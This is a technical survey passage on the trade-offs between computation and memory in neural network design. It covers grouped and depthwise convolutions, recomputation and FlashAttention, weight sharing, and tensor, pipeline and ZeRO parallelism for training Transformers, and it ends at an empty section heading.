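A layer with K×K filters that turns M input maps into N output maps, each r×r, takes K²MNr² multiply-adds. In an example from *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), a 3×3 layer with 512 input maps and 512 output maps, each 14×14, takes 462 million. Designers found several ways to avoid performing all of these operations.

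GoogLeNet relies on 1×1 filters, which combine the input maps at a single position. They take only MNr² multiply-adds, and a few of them can reduce the number of maps before a larger filter is applied. In GoogLeNet's first Inception module (its repeating unit, with several filter sizes side by side), applying 32 filters of 5×5 directly to all 192 input maps would take 120 million multiply-adds. Instead, 16 filters of 1×1 first reduce the input to 16 maps, and the two steps together take 12 million.

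Theoretical work had suggested to Szegedy and colleagues a network with only selected connections between individual filters. They rejected this design because chips handled scattered connections so inefficiently that, in their judgement, even a hundredfold cut in arithmetic would not have been worthwhile. The Inception module approximates such a network with small dense layers, which chips handle well.

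ResNet's bottleneck block saves computation by using one layer of 1×1 filters to reduce the number of maps before a 3×3 layer and another to restore it afterwards. With an internal width of n maps, the block takes r²(Mn + K²n² + nN) multiply-adds. For Howard and colleagues' layer, reducing 512 maps to 128 lowers the total to 55 million.

Grouped convolution, which AlexNet used to split layers across its two GPUs, divides the number of multiply-adds by the number of groups. With 32 groups, the example layer would take 14 million, but each filter would take only 16 of the 512 maps as input. *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Girshick and colleagues, 2016) describes ResNeXt, which puts the grouped layer inside a bottleneck, where the 1×1 layers mix the maps from different groups. ResNeXt uses the saved operations to widen the bottleneck, which in the example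 can have 256 maps instead of 128 and still take 55 million multiply-adds.

Xie and colleagues tested this trade on ResNet-50 while holding its operation and parameter counts nearly constant. Increasing the number of groups from 1 to 32 lowered top-1 error from 23.9 to 22.2 percent. Training error fell too, so the gain did not come from reduced overfitting.

Depthwise separable convolution takes grouping to its limit, with one group per map. Each map has its own 3×3 filter, and a 1×1 layer then combines the results. This takes r²(K²M + MN) multiply-adds, which is 1/N + 1/K² of the ordinary layer's number, or slightly more than a ninth for 3×3 filters. Howard and colleagues built MobileNet, a network for phones, almost entirely from these pairs of layers. It took 0.57 billion multiply-adds, compared with 4.87 billion for the same network built from ordinary layers, and its accuracy was 70.6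 percent instead of 71.7 percent.

The table puts the example layer through each design.

| Version of the 14×14, 512-map layer | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds (millions) | Activations per image | FLOPs per byte in the 3×3 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3×3 | 2.36 | 462 | 100,000 | 1,152 |
| Bottleneck, 128 maps wide | 0.28 | 55 | 151,000 | 288 |
| Bottleneck, 256 maps wide, 32 groups | 0.28 | 55 | 201,000 | 18 |
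| Depthwise separable | 0.27 | 52 | 201,000 | 2.25 |

All three alternatives cut the arithmetic and the weights by a factor of eight or nine, but they produce 50 to 100 percent more activations. The last column assumes 32-bit numbers and a batch large enough to make the traffic in weights negligible. If each 3×3 filter reads g maps, every output takes 18g FLOPs. For each output, the chip reads one 4-byte number and writes another, so the arithmetic intensity is 18g/8, or 2.25g FLOPs per byte.

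### Fewer operations, but not much faster

In *Deep Roots*, Ioannou and colleagues divided ResNet-50's 3×3 layers into groups, using up to 64 groups in the early layers and fewer in later ones. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they kept the layers at their original width, so the arithmetic fell by 45 percent, from 3.86 to 2.11 billion multiply-adds, while accuracy barely changed. The time per image fell by 31 percent on a CPU, from 621 to 426 milliseconds, but by only 12 percent on a GPU, from 11.6 to 10.2 milliseconds. A version with fewer groups and 15 percent more arithmetic was slightly faster on the GPU, at 10.1 milliseconds.

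Ioannou and colleagues blamed the software they used, Caffe, which ran each group as a separate small matrix multiplication. Starting one could take about as long as computing it. Batching the multiplications made a grouped version of GoogLeNet 25 percent faster than with plain Caffe, though still slower than with NVIDIA's library.

Xie and colleagues also expected better software to make ResNeXt faster. In their tests, a training step took 0.95 seconds for ResNeXt-101 and 0.70 for ResNet-101, which does about the same amount of arithmetic. The gap remained four years later, when *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), which introduced the RegNet family of networks, reported training times of 31.8 hours for ResNeXt-101 and 20.4 for ResNet-101.

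Grouping can cut running time by less than it cuts multiplications. Software is part of the reason, and memory traffic explains much of the rest, because a grouped layer still reads and writes the same feature maps. A CPU has much less arithmetic speed relative to its memory bandwidth than a GPU does, so it gains more from doing fewer multiplications.

*ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) isolated this effect in stacks of 1×1 layers by raising the number of groups while widening the layers to keep the arithmetic constant. For c₁ input maps and c₂ output maps of h×w positions in g groups, the paper counts hw(c₁ + c₂) + c₁c₂/g memory accesses, the first term for maps and the second for weights. By this formula, going from 1 group of 128 maps to 8 groups with 360 maps in total increases the accesses 2.8-fold. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming GPU, this change cut the speed by a factor of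 3.9. The factor was 1.9 for layers four times as wide, which do more arithmetic per access, and only 1.4 for the narrow layers on a phone processor.

The group also replaced one 1×1 layer with four smaller ones in sequence, again keeping the total arithmetic the same. The GPU ran at less than a third of its former speed because it had less work to do in parallel at any moment, while the phone processor slowed by 4 percent. This suggests that modules with many small branches, such as GoogLeNet's, run slowly on GPUs for the amount of arithmetic they do.

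Whole networks showed the same pattern. The table gives Ma and colleagues' measurements for five small networks of similar cost.

| Network | Multiply-adds (millions) | Top-1 error | GPU, batches per second | Phone, images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 569 | 29.4% | 247 | 6.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 591 | 25.1% | 217 | 6.7 |
| MobileNet v2 | 587 | 26.7% | 137 | 5.4 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 524 | 26.3% | 133 | 6.4 |
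| IGCV2 | 564 | 29.3% | 81 | 4.9 |

On the GPU, the fastest network was three times as fast as the slowest, although their amounts of arithmetic differed by only 1 percent. IGCV2 uses many groups. ShuffleNet v1 also groups its 1×1 layers, then shuffles the maps so that each group in the next layer receives some from every earlier group. AlexNet's third layer had similarly mixed maps across groups by reading from both GPUs. ShuffleNet v2 keeps the shuffle and the depthwise layers but returns to ungrouped 1×1 layers. It also passes half of the maps around each block unchanged, which saves arithmetic and memory traffic.

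### Activations as a guide to speed

The depthwise layer is the extreme case, with only 2.25 FLOPs per byte of memory traffic. An H100 must perform about 20 FLOPs per byte to keep its ordinary 32-bit units busy, so the layer can reach at most about 11 percent of their peak speed. The layer would have been memory-bound even on AlexNet's GTX 580, which required 8 FLOPs per byte.

Shorter number formats make the mismatch worse. In BF16, the intensities double to 4.5 for the depthwise step and 256 for the 1×1 step, but the H100's break-even rises to 295. Both steps are then memory-bound and move the same amount of data, so they should take about the same time, even though the 1×1 step does 57 times as much arithmetic.

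Howard and colleagues knew that a low operation count was not enough to make a network fast, and they chose 1×1 layers partly because software can run them directly as matrix multiplications. They write that MobileNet spends 95 percent of its "computation time" in these layers, but the figure in their table is a share of multiply-adds. The share of running time would have been lower wherever memory access slowed the depthwise layers.

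The number of activations, counted as the outputs of all convolutional layers, predicted speed on GPUs better than the number of operations did. In *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021), Dollár, Singh and Girshick enlarged a small network in four ways and timed the training of each version on eight GPUs. Across all versions, training time correlated at 0.99 with activations, 0.81 with operations and 0.56 with parameters. The correlation with activations was weaker across different base networks (0.95), and the largest models took longer than their activations predicted because arithmetic had begun to limit their speed.

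A stack of d layers, each with w feature maps of r×r positions, takes dw²r² multiply-adds for 1×1 filters and produces dwr² activations. That is w multiply-adds per activation, so wider layers do more arithmetic for every number they move. In a grouped layer, the ratio is only the width of one group. Doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the activations, while quadrupling the depth quadruples both. Dollár and colleagues therefore recommended enlarging networks mostly by adding width. One network they enlarged this way was faster and more accurate than EfficientNet-B4, despite doing four times the arithmetic.

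EfficientNet, a 2019 family of networks built on depthwise layers, had grown in depth, width and image resolution together. The RegNet study retrained it under the same conditions as its own networks:

| | EfficientNet-B5 | RegNetY-8.0GF |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds (billions) | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Activations per image (millions) | 98.9 | 18.0 |
| Training batch on 8 GPUs | 64 | 512 |
| Time to classify 64 images (ms) | 504 | 113 |
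| Training time (hours) | 135 | 28 |
| Top-1 error | 21.5% | 20.1% |

The comparison understates EfficientNet's accuracy, since its designers had reached 16.7 percent with longer training and other enhancements. However, those changes would not have made the network run faster. At the smallest sizes, EfficientNet was the more accurate of the two families.

Activations also explain why memory remained a limit. At 4 bytes each, EfficientNet-B5's convolutional outputs fill about 400 MB per image, compared with 72 MB for the RegNet model. GoogLeNet's designers had earlier trained on CPUs and estimated that a few high-end GPUs could train the network within a week, with memory as the main limitation. They used ordinary layers at the start of the network, where the maps are largest, partly to save memory.

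Later Inception networks replaced large filters with sequences of smaller ones, which reduced arithmetic but added activations to store. According to *The Ramifications of Making Deep Neural Networks Compact* (2020), a P100 GPU could run GoogLeNet with a batch of 128 images, but Inception-V2 ran out of memory. Memory also limited depth. Ioannou and colleagues chose ResNet-50 for their experiments because it was the largest ResNet that Caffe could fit on eight GPUs.

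### Filter groups after AlexNet

Xie and colleagues called AlexNet's grouped convolution an "engineering compromise". They wrote that by 2016 software libraries supported it mainly so that people could still run AlexNet. ResNeXt instead used it to improve accuracy without increasing the number of operations, on GPUs that could each hold the whole network.

That advantage nearly disappears when the networks are compared by running time. In the RegNet study's tests, ResNeXt-101 had an error of 20.7 percent and took 137 milliseconds for 64 images, while ResNet-101 had an error of 21.4 percent and took 90 milliseconds. The deeper ResNet-152, which also has no groups, had an error of 20.9 percent and took 130 milliseconds.

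Grouped convolutions did better in networks designed around them. *Designing Network Design Spaces* sampled hundreds of small networks at random, trained them briefly and looked for what the best had in common. Grouped layers beat depthwise ones, and the best group width increased with the size of the network. The best networks also omitted the narrowing inside each block that ResNet had introduced to save training time. One of the resulting networks, RegNetX-3.2GF, took 57 milliseconds and had an error of 21.7 percent, compared with 53 milliseconds and 23.2 percent for ResNet-50.

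## Spending extra computation to save memory in training

Memory for activations limited the depth and batch size of convolutional networks. Designers can get around such a limit by changing the architecture, or they can keep the architecture and change the training program, usually so that it discards some activations and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. Since the forward pass is a third of the arithmetic in training, repeating all of it once increases the total by a third.

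### Checkpointing

With checkpointing, the program stores the activations of only some layers. During the backward pass, it runs forward again from the nearest stored layer to recompute the missing activations.

Suppose a network has L layers of equal size, divided into k segments. The program stores one set of activations for each segment, plus the L/k sets inside the segment it is working back through, so memory use peaks at k + L/k sets. This peak is smallest when k = √L, where it equals 2√L. A network of 100 layers then needs room for 20 sets of activations instead of 100. Each layer runs forward only one extra time, however deep the network is.

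Checkpointing came from older work on computing derivatives automatically. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) turned it into a general method for neural networks, with a planner that chooses the segments when layers differ in size. They tested it on ResNets with batches of 32 images, using a Titan X graphics card and counting a convolution with its normalisation and ReLU as one layer. Reusing memory that was no longer needed cut consumption by a factor of two to three, but they still could not train a ResNet deeper than about 200 layers. With checkpointing, a 1,000-layer ResNet took less than 7 GB instead of 48 GB. Training took about 30 percent longer, close to the predicted third.

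The sevenfold saving is smaller than the 16-fold the formula gives for 1,000 equal layers, probably because the layers of a ResNet are far from equal. Applying the method again inside each segment can reduce storage to about log₂L sets, or 10 for 1,000 layers, but the forward arithmetic then grows in proportion to L log L. Chen and colleagues did not expect this version to be used much.

### Reversible layers

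A reversible network can do without most stored activations because the program can calculate each layer's input from its output. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, built a version of ResNet called RevNet this way. Each block splits its feature maps into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small stacks of convolutional layers. To go backwards, the program computes x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). F and G do not have to be invertible themselves, since each half changes only by an amount that the program can work out from the other half.

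Reversible blocks restrict the architecture in two ways. The feature maps must divide into two groups, and a block cannot shrink them, because shrinking loses information. ResNets shrink their maps at a handful of places, and RevNet stores the activations there in the usual way. The number of these places does not grow with depth, so this storage does not grow either. Each reversible block is as deep as two ordinary ones, so RevNet has about half as many blocks, each about twice as wide.

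These restrictions hardly affected accuracy. RevNet-104 had a top-1 error of 23.10 percent on ImageNet, compared with 23.01 percent for a ResNet-101 of nearly the same size. Each GPU could process 128 images at once instead of 32. Rounding errors built up as the program reconstructed layer after layer, but the gradients stayed close to the exact ones and training was not noticeably worse.

In theory, reversible layers add a third to the arithmetic, the same as checkpointing. In practice, an update took 1.5 to 2 times as long, partly because the forward and backward passes take about equal time on a GPU. Checkpointing works with any architecture, so reversible layers are worth using only when the 2√L sets of activations it stores still take too much memory. Gomez and colleagues fit a 600-layer RevNet on a single GPU, but it was too slow to be practical.

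### Recomputing only part of a Transformer layer

Some activations use a lot of memory but need very little arithmetic to recompute. Korthikanti and colleagues give the activation memory of a Transformer layer as sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes. The second term comes from the table of attention scores. Training keeps five bytes for each score: two for the softmax output, one for a mask that randomly switches off some scores, and two for the masked result. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, the second term is 80, or 70 percent of the total.

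Selective recomputation discards these values and keeps the rest. Full recomputation applies checkpointing to every layer and keeps only each layer's input. The table gives the memory for one GPT-3 sequence of 2,048 tokens. It also gives the extra time that Korthikanti and colleagues measured on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, divided among eight A100 GPUs.

| Method | Bytes stored per layer | GPT-3, 96 layers | Extra time, 22B model |
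|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | sbh(34 + 5as/h) | 275 GB | none |
| Selective recomputation | 34sbh | 82 GB | 7% |
| Full recomputation | 2sbh | 5 GB | 39% |

Korthikanti and colleagues estimate that selective recomputation adds 2.7 percent more computation for GPT-3, which seems too high. For each sequence, a training step takes 72sh² FLOPs per layer for multiplications by the weights and 12s²h for multiplications that involve attention scores. The attention multiplications make up 2.7 percent of the total in GPT-3, but that includes both the forward and the backward pass. Selective recomputation repeats only the forward part, which is 0.9 percent of the total.

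The same count gives 1.8 percent for the 22-billion-parameter model, but the measured time rose by 7 percent. The repeated steps do few FLOPs for each number they read, so memory bandwidth probably accounts for most of the difference.

Even so, the selective method adds much less computation than full recomputation. Combined with a better way of dividing activations among GPUs, it made training 29 to 32 percent faster than with full recomputation for models of 22 billion to a trillion parameters. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a guide for users of its training software, recommends trying selective recomputation first and full recomputation only if the model still does not fit in memory.

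### FlashAttention

Recomputation can also make training faster, if reading a stored value takes longer than calculating it again. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applied this to attention. An ordinary program writes the table of scores to HBM, reads it back for the softmax, writes the result, and then reads that result to average the values. An A100 GPU also has 192 KB of on-chip memory beside each of its 108 processing units. This memory delivers about 19 TB/s, compared with 1.5 to 2.0 TB/s for HBM, but it is far too small to hold the whole table.

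FlashAttention therefore works through the table in blocks that fit on the chip. This complicates the softmax, which divides each exponential by the sum over a whole row. For each row, the program keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum of e^(score − m) over the scores so far. When a new block contains a larger score, the program multiplies the old sum and the partial output by e^(m_old − m_new) before adding the new terms. After the last block, the result equals that of ordinary attention, apart from rounding.

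The program stores only the output and these two numbers per row. In the backward pass, it recomputes each block of scores on the chip. Storage therefore grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square.

In a test on an A100 with the dimensions of a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than ordinary attention but cut HBM traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the total time for the forward and backward passes from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Many earlier approximate forms of attention needed fewer FLOPs, but Dao and colleagues note that they were often no faster in practice because they ignored memory traffic.

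The saving also allowed longer inputs. The first Transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens, was trained with FlashAttention. However, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that both the arithmetic and the HBM traffic still grow with the square of the sequence length, although the constant for the traffic is far smaller.

FlashAttention now does much of what selective recomputation used to do. According to NVIDIA, software that uses FlashAttention often does not need to recompute attention separately. For mixture-of-experts models and long sequences, NVIDIA recommends recomputing other small parts of the layer, such as normalisation and activation functions.

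On newer chips, the bottleneck in attention has moved again. NVIDIA's B200 has 2.25 times the 16-bit matrix speed of the H100, but the same number of units for computing exponentials and the same on-chip memory bandwidth. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri and colleagues, 2026) reaches 71 percent of the B200's peak speed by working around both limits. In the forward pass, exponentials take as long as the matrix multiplications, so the program calculates some of them with a polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic units, which takes more arithmetic but relieves the scarcer exponential units.

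On-chip memory is the slowest part of the backward pass. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports FlashAttention-4's estimates for one block of work as 2,688 clock cycles for memory and 2,560 for multiplication. Even so, *FlashAttention-4* recomputes the attention scores instead of storing them.

### Host memory and smaller optimizers

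Instead of recomputing activations, a program can move them to the CPU's memory and fetch them back for the backward pass, which uses bandwidth between the CPU and GPU instead of extra arithmetic. With their vDNN system, Rhu and colleagues trained VGG-16 with batches of 256 images, which requires 28 GB, on a Titan X with 12 GB. They estimated that vDNN was 18 percent slower than a card with enough memory would have been. They also extended VGG to 416 convolutional layers and trained it with batches of 32. This required 67 GB, of which vDNN kept only 4.2 GB on the GPU, with no noticeable loss of speed.

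The transfers add no time when the GPU has enough arithmetic to do in the meantime. The link to the CPU carried about 12.8 GB/s and the Titan X had a peak of 7 TFLOP/s, so a layer had to perform about 550 FLOPs for each byte moved. A 3×3 layer with 512 input and output maps performs about 2,300 FLOPs per byte in the forward pass, but one with 64 maps performs only 290. Offloading works with any architecture but suits wide layers best. During a depthwise layer, which performs 4.5 FLOPs per byte, the GPU would be idle nearly all the time.

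None of these methods reduces the 16 bytes per parameter that training with Adam needs for weights, gradients and optimizer records. Adafactor, published by Noam Shazeer and Mitchell Stern in 2018, shrinks the optimizer records. Adam stores a running average of the squared gradient for every weight. Adafactor stores only the averages for each row and column of a weight matrix and estimates the individual values from them. For an 8,192×8,192 matrix, that means 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million. Adafactor can also omit Adam's running average of the gradient itself, which brings the total down to about 8 bytes per parameter.

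A current example is Muon, which keeps one running average per weight instead of two, so it needs 12 bytes per parameter. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, used a variant of it for the weight matrices of their language models. Muon's main benefit is faster learning, and the memory saving is secondary. Each update requires extra matrix multiplications, typically five rounds of three, which add about 1 percent to the arithmetic of training for a layer 8,192 numbers wide and a batch of four million tokens.

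### Sharing weights between layers

A network can also save memory by using the same weights in several layers. If twelve layers share one set of weights, the program stores a twelfth as many weights but does the same amount of arithmetic and keeps the same number of activations. Sharing should therefore help when memory for weights is the main limit and hurt when computation is.

In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried this because they expected the memory of GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) to limit the growth of language models. Their model is a version of BERT that shares the same weights across all layers and stores its vocabulary more compactly. The scores in the table are averages over five language tests after the same number of training steps.

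| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers | Width | Training speed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 334 | 24 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 85.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 | 24 | 1,024 | 1.7 | 82.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 60 | 24 | 2,048 | 0.6 | 85.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 | 12 | 4,096 | 0.3 | 88.7 |

ALBERT-xxlarge, which uses the same weights in every layer, has 30 percent fewer parameters than BERT-large but trained about three times more slowly. Without sharing, its layers would have had 2.4 billion weights, and training would have taken about 39 GB of memory before activations. Sharing let a very wide network fit in memory but did not reduce the arithmetic needed to train it.

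Despite its slower training, ALBERT-xxlarge outscored BERT-large when Lan and colleagues trained both for about the same time, with 88.7 after 32 hours against 87.2 after 34. But they did not train an equally wide network with separate weights, so the advantage may come from the width rather than the sharing. In a smaller network of fixed width, sharing all the weights lowered the average score by 1.5 to 2.5 points, mostly because of the sharing in the feed-forward blocks.

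Sharing weights across layers did not become standard. *SMELT* (2026), a study of weight sharing, still uses a Transformer with separate weights in every layer as its standard baseline. Interest has revived in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. Huginn and Ouro, two looped language models from 2025 with around 3 billion parameters, often match much larger models, but Schwethelm and colleagues point out that the compute needed to train looped models rises with every loop.

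Schwethelm and colleagues measured how repeating a block of layers compares with adding separate blocks. They trained 116 models that each performed 20 layers' worth of computation per token. The ordinary models had 20 separate layers. The looped ones had two separate layers at each end and a shared block in the middle, which ran two, four or eight times. The results fitted a rule in which r passes through a block are worth r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes are therefore worth about 1.9 separate blocks, although they require as much arithmetic as four.

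In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. Compared with the 580-million-parameter model, it stores 29 percent fewer weights and needs about 70 percent more computation. Checkpointing reduces the memory used for activations by a much larger fraction and needs a third more computation.

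At equal training compute, models with two loops had a loss 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher than ordinary ones. (Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, in units called nats.) *Truncate or Not?* (2026) found a much smaller penalty. Its two-loop models came within 0.008 nats of ordinary ones with 27 to 32 percent fewer parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables. In one test, the looped model beat the ordinary one when given 8 percent more compute. The two studies' compute budgets overlap, so the difference probably comes from how the models were designed or trained. Neither study found that looping lowered the loss at equal compute when it also reduced the number of parameters.

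Looping looks better when the number of weights is fixed. *Parcae* (2026) trained models of 140 and 370 million parameters, splitting each compute budget in different ways between more loops and more data. The best number of loops rose roughly as the 0.4th power of the budget. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports a similar advantage for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Models with two loops and 80 training tokens per parameter reached a given loss with fewer FLOPs than ordinary models with 160 tokens per parameter.

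*SMELT* removed the shortage of weights by using mixture-of-experts models, which store many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they are narrower, and they have more sub-networks to replace the weights lost by narrowing. One is 1,056 numbers wide instead of 1,280 and has 288 sub-networks per layer instead of 192. With arithmetic, total weights and KV cache all closely matched, looping saved 6.8 to 18.0 percent of the training computation needed to reach a given loss, but it saved no memory.

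### Effects on the architecture

| Method | Memory saved | Cost | Restriction on the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpointing | Activations fall from L sets to about 2√L | About 30% more time | None |
| Reversible layers | Activations no longer grow with depth | 50–100% more time | Two groups of maps, no shrinking within a block |
| Selective recomputation | 70% of activations in GPT-3 | 7% more time in a 22B model | None |
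| FlashAttention | Table of attention scores | 13% more arithmetic in attention, but less time | None |
| Offloading | 28 GB job runs on a 12 GB card | 18% of speed | None, but wide layers work best |
| Muon | 4 of 16 bytes per parameter | About 1% more arithmetic | None |
| Four loops | 29% of weights at equal loss | About 70% more arithmetic | Repeated layers are identical |

Only reversible layers and shared weights change the network itself. The other methods let designers choose its depth and sequence length with much less concern for memory, as long as they can accept the extra time. This is probably one reason designs that save memory by restricting the architecture have had trouble competing.

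The weights still need too much memory for one GPU. Training GPT-3 with Muon, at 12 bytes per parameter, would take 2.1 TB even with no activations, more than seven times the memory of a Rubin GPU.

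## Dividing a Transformer among many chips

Training GPT-3 with Adam, which needs 16 bytes per parameter instead of Muon's 12, takes 2.8 TB of memory, enough to fill 35 chips of 80 GB each. A single chip would also be far too slow, even with enough memory. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that one V100, NVIDIA's leading GPU of 2017, would need about 288 years to train GPT-3.

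Data parallelism speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs for weights, gradients and optimizer state, because every chip keeps a full copy of them. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that it ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on GPUs with 32 GB. Larger models have to be divided among the chips, along with the training data. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, and pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers. A third method, ZeRO, keeps data parallelism but divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the chips instead of duplicating them.

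### Splitting the matrices in a layer

The feed-forward block of a Transformer computes f(XA)B, where X is the input, A widens each vector from h numbers to 4h, f is a non-linear function and B shrinks the result back to h. If each GPU held only some rows of A, it could compute only part of each sum in XA. The GPUs would have to add their parts before applying f, because f(u + v) is not f(u) + f(v).

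*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) avoided this exchange by giving each GPU some of the columns of A. Each GPU then has complete values for its share of the 4h numbers and can apply f to them without data from the other GPUs. It multiplies the results by the matching rows of B, producing a table of the full output size whose entries are partial sums. The GPUs add these tables in an operation called an all-reduce, which leaves each GPU with the total.

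Attention divides easily because each head calculates its own scores and averages. Each GPU takes whole heads and the matching rows of the output matrix, and another all-reduce adds the results. The backward pass needs two more, which makes four per layer. Every GPU repeats small operations such as normalisation because that is faster than sending the results.

Each layer of GPT-3 is 12,288 numbers wide and has 96 heads and 1.8 billion weights. If the eight GPUs of a server share a layer, each holds 12 heads and 6,144 of the 49,152 columns of A. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, each all-reduce adds together one table from every GPU. Each table has 25 million numbers and takes up 50 MB in 16-bit format. With t GPUs, each GPU sends 2(t − 1)/t times the size of the table, which is 88 MB here. Over the four all-reduces, each GPU sends 352 MB per layer for each sequence.

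The arithmetic for this layer and sequence is 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which takes eight A100s 9.2 milliseconds at their peak of 312 TFLOP/s each. NVLink, NVIDIA's link between the GPUs in a server, carries 300 GB/s in each direction on an A100, so the traffic takes 1.2 milliseconds. The cluster that Narayanan and colleagues used connected its servers through InfiniBand network cards, which carry 25 GB/s per GPU. If the eight GPUs were in eight separate servers, the traffic would take 14 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic.

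Leaving aside the attention scores, each GPU performs 4.5h/(t − 1) FLOPs for every byte it sends, where h is the layer's width and t is the number of GPUs that share it. Wider layers can therefore use slower links, while splitting a layer among more GPUs requires faster ones. GPT-3 split among eight GPUs performs 7,900 FLOPs per byte. That is enough to keep an A100 busy over NVLink, which requires about 1,040, but not over InfiniBand, which requires about 12,500. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers with 16 V100s each, the GPUs ran at less than 5 percent of their peak speed.

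The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism altogether when it trained DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes this to the limited NVLink bandwidth of its GPUs, H800s. These are H100s that NVIDIA slowed to comply with export rules, and their NVLink reaches about 160 GB/s in practice. At that speed, an H800 needs about 6,200 FLOPs per byte, but an ordinary layer of DeepSeek-V3's width, 7,168, would perform only 4,600 when split eight ways. (Most of the model's layers are mixtures of experts, so this is only a rough guide.)

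### Giving each chip different layers

In pipeline parallelism, each chip or server holds a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. A stage sends the output of its last layer to the next stage and receives gradients back from it. For GPT-3, each of these transfers is 50 MB per sequence, regardless of how many layers the stage has. *GPipe* (2018), a paper on Google's pipeline system, reports that pipeline parallelism works well even on chips without fast links.

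Narayanan and colleagues reduced the traffic further by combining the two methods. After an all-reduce, all eight GPUs in a server hold the same output. Each GPU therefore sends only an eighth of it, 6.3 MB, through its own network card, and the GPUs in the next server reassemble the full output over NVLink.

A pipeline leaves some stages idle part of the time. At the start of a batch, the later stages have nothing to work on, and at the end the early stages wait for the last gradients. To keep more stages busy at once, the system divides the batch into m microbatches and sends them through one after another. With p stages, each stage works for m steps and waits for p − 1, so the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the working time. For 12 stages and 96 microbatches, that is 11 percent. GPipe reports that the idle time was negligible with at least four times as many microbatches as stages, although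 by the formula it could be almost 25 percent of the working time at that ratio.

If each stage ran all its forward passes first, it would have to store activations for all m microbatches. Narayanan and colleagues use a schedule that soon alternates between one forward and one backward pass, so a stage never stores activations for more than p microbatches. They also assign each GPU several smaller groups of layers, so a GPU might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. With v groups on each GPU, the idle time falls to (p − 1)/(vm), but the stages send v times as much data. Dividing the layers this way raised training speed by up to 10 percent.

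Fast links across more chips can make a pipeline unnecessary. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on TPUs with 16 GiB of memory per core. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the weights and optimizer state took 2.5 TiB, the full memory of 160 cores. Fast links connect all 1,024 chips in a TPU "pod", and data and tensor parallelism within a pod added only about 10 percent overhead, so DeepMind used pipelining only between pods.

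### Removing duplicate copies

Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO to save memory without dividing the computation of a layer. Each of N data-parallel chips takes responsibility for updating 1/N of the weights. There are three stages:

| What the chips divide | Bytes per parameter on each chip | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 chips | Numbers sent per parameter and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 2 |
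| Optimizer records | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 2 |
| Also gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 2 |
| Also weights | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 3 |

ZeRO's first two stages add no traffic compared with ordinary data parallelism, where an all-reduce of the gradients takes two steps. Each chip first collects the gradient sums for its share of the weights, then sends them to all the others. With ZeRO, a chip instead uses its sums to update its share of the weights and sends out the new weights. In the third stage, the chips also have to fetch each layer's weights just before its forward pass, discard them, and fetch them again for the backward pass.

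For GPT-3, the third stage moves 1.05 TB per GPU for every batch. Adding GPUs while keeping the batch the same size does not reduce this amount, but it leaves each GPU with less arithmetic. Narayanan and colleagues compared ZeRO's third stage with their combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism by training GPT-3 with batches of 1,536 sequences:

| A100 GPUs | ZeRO, TFLOP/s per GPU | Combination, TFLOP/s per GPU | ZeRO, days for 300 billion tokens | Combination, days |
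|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 153 | 90 | 84 |
| 768 | 88 | 149 | 74 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 141 | 74 | 23 |

With ZeRO, adding the last 768 GPUs saved no time. The comparison is somewhat harsh because ZeRO can also be combined with tensor parallelism, and the group did not test that combination.

ZeRO works with any architecture, but it assumes that the optimizer can update each weight separately. Adam can, whereas Muon needs the gradients of a whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's latest family of models, describes a compromise for training with Muon. Each GPU receives whole matrices, up to five outside the expert layers, and an algorithm balances the load. The GPUs pad their shares to equal size, which typically takes less than 10 percent more memory.

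### Matching the traffic to the links

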